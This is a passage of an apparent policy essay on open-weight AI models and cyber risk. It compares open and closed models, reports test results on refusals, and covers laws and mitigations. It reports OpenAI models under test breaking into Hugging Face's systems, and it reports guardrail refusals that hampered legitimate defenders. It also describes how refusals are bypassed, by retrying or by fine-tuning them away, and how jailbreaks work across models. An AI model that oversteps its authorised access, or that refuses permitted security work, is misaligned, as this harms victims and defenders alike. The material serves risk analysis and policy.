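Every release complies with the rule, yet with four releases a year the rate rises ninefold in three years. An absolute ceiling of 15% would have blocked the seventh release. A marginal rule with a fixed baseline, such as allowing no more than double the starting rate, would have blocked the fourth.

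The marginal argument still has force. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, a developer that holds back gives up the benefits of release and delays the harm by only a few weeks. But every developer can justify a release this way by pointing to the others. An absolute ceiling achieves little unless most developers observe it, because one release above it makes everyone else's restraint less useful.

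There is also disagreement about what belongs in the baseline, because closed models can help criminals too. The safety organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that work across many requests in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. However, the providers of these models can still patch them and close accounts.

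Commentators recently disagreed about how much difference open weights make. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with unusual hacking skill, and the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. That autumn Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level and that little had changed more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thought an accidental release of Mythos would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a sudden break.

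A wave of serious software flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. A month is a short time to judge by, especially when attackers can run a model unobserved. An acceleration can also be a serious danger, as it is in the hypothetical series of releases.

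Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that GLM-5.3 built working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious page.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models determines how long a skill that closed models now have will be available only under a provider's controls. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap by finding when a public closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index. As of December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it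 grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and two tests of cybersecurity skill, by AISI and by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published.

| Estimate | What it measures | Date | Gap |
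|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

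Open models seem to trail further in cybersecurity than overall. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and later concluded that it had narrowed. Epoch's more recent figure is at the upper end of AISI's new range, but the tests differ, so it isn't clear whether the gap is still closing. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest closed American models.

The estimated gap also depends on the choice of test within a single study. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8 to 10 months where the questions were private but only 4 to 6 where they were public. Open-weight developers may have tuned their models toward the public questions, in which case the smaller estimates understate the gap. All these figures are also measured from the public release of a closed model, and the laboratories may have had the same ability earlier.

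An attacker choosing between models also cares about refusals and price. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. A model that is months behind may therefore be more useful for some crimes, although at least two criminal services chose jailbroken commercial models instead.

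### The case for publishing weights

Model refusals can obstruct people doing authorised security work. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test accidentally broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack carried out entirely by an autonomous agent system, and a response that relied largely on the company's own use of AI. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported that guardrails on American models had hampered the defence. The company turned to GLM-5.2, which it could run without anyone's permission.

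This is stronger evidence that refusals do harm than the comparison by David and Gervais, in which the official models failed without refusing. But it is one incident, and open weights weren't the only possible remedy. Hugging Face later joined OpenAI's trusted-access programme, which gives approved defenders access for this kind of work. That helps a large company more than a small one that hasn't applied and needs help during an attack.

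Publishing weights also protects privacy, because a hospital or law firm can run a downloaded model without sending records to a provider, and the provider can't change or withdraw a model the organisation depends on. Independent safety research needs weights too. Rodríguez, Gupta and their colleagues could examine why refusals weaken when models have tools only because they could look inside them. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites a New Zealand broadcaster's speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a tool that lets East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone without a signal.

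Some of these benefits are stronger arguments against restriction than others. A speech model for te reo Māori doesn't need to be able to break into networks, so a rule covering only the most capable hacking agents wouldn't affect it. But an agent that is good at finding and fixing bugs is close to being able to exploit them. If developers held back such models, or weakened them as Moonshot says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, security researchers and ordinary programmers would lose some of the benefit.

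Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, has also warned that near-frontier ability is now available to anyone "with no guardrails". Delangue and Kurtz have commercial interests, since Hugging Face distributes open models and CrowdStrike sells protection. The evidence on speed favours Papadatos, because attackers can use a new model the day it appears, while defenders must also test and install the fixes it helps them find. Over longer periods, the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how many flaws remain to be found.

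### Measures that remain

If refusals don't last, a developer or government has to rely on other measures.

| Measure | Who must act | Effect on an agent already stripped of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with refusals removed | Developer, before release | None, though a bad result can stop the release |
| Filtering training data | Developer, before training | Missing knowledge stays missing until someone supplies it |
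| Staged release | Developer | None once the weights are out, but it buys time |
| Hosting rules | Sites that distribute models | Makes copies harder to find |
| Protection at sites and accounts | Owners of the likely targets | The same as against any other attacker |

The most direct response to the argument for caution is to test the model with its refusals removed. For agents, the test should use long tasks with tools, and include harmless versions of those tasks to show whether removing refusals damaged the model. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss came closest to this. Developers should also publish in advance what result would stop the release.

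Filtering removes dangerous material before the model learns from it, whereas unlearning tries to make a trained model forget it, which the RMU results show fine-tuning can largely undo. Filtering should work best for specialised knowledge that ordinary users seldom need, such as parts of biology. It looks much weaker for agents that commit fraud or break into networks, because they rely mostly on ordinary writing, coding and tool use. An agent with a browser can also look up some of what it never learned.

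Under a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service, then to selected testers, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming is found. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before its planned release. The interval before release gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities the model can find. Defenders already have a similar interval while open-weight models catch up with the most capable closed ones, which AISI describes as a window for preparation. A delay of a few weeks may be too short to fix much, and competition discourages longer delays.

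Hosting rules apply directly to altered copies of models, but sites enforce them loosely. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but many others remained. Removing models that advertise criminal use would do little harm to honest users, but removing every uncensored model would also harm people who write fiction or test defences.

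Defences at the target don't depend on which model the attacker runs or whether anyone altered it. Banks can confirm unusual payments through another channel, email services can limit bulk sending, and companies can disable leaked passwords, the kind of weakness behind most of the Rhysida affiliate's successes. Lee's result also gives software makers a reason to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. The burden falls on the potential victims, many of them small organisations with no security staff. These defences also help less against harassment and propaganda, which don't require a break-in.

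Filters that developers place around an open model, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, help honest companies that deploy the model. Someone building a malicious agent can leave the filters out, just as a customer who trains on their own hardware avoids Bait.

### Laws and altered models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The law treats making a model available for others to modify as deployment, so it covers publishing weights. But it largely lets developers choose how to assess their models and doesn't require them to test a model with its refusals removed.

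A person who downloads a model and strips its refusals will almost never meet the revenue threshold. The law may not cover some of the original models either. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, probably less than a fifth of the computing threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. It uses the same revenue threshold, so it too regulates large developers and not the people who alter their models. Ordinary criminal law still applies to anyone who uses an altered agent for fraud or hacking.

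Congress has considered measures that would act earlier. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23, 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Developers can't throttle a copy on someone else's computer, so unless the bill exempts published weights, the requirement would be either impossible to meet or a ban on publishing them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before developers release an advanced model. That review could account for altered models, but only if the regulator tests models with their refusals removed. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which seems a poor fit for an agent that does what its criminal owner trained it to do.

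The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk reportedly didn't cover open models when The Next Web described it, and Mozilla says Washington debated banning them over the summer and decided against it.

Existing negligence law could fill part of the gap. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and might face claims over a model that criminals can easily customise. A court would have to decide whether the developer or the person who altered the model caused the harm, and what precautions were reasonable when no known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning. A developer would have a stronger defence if it had tested its model with refusals removed and acted on the results than if it had tested only the published version.
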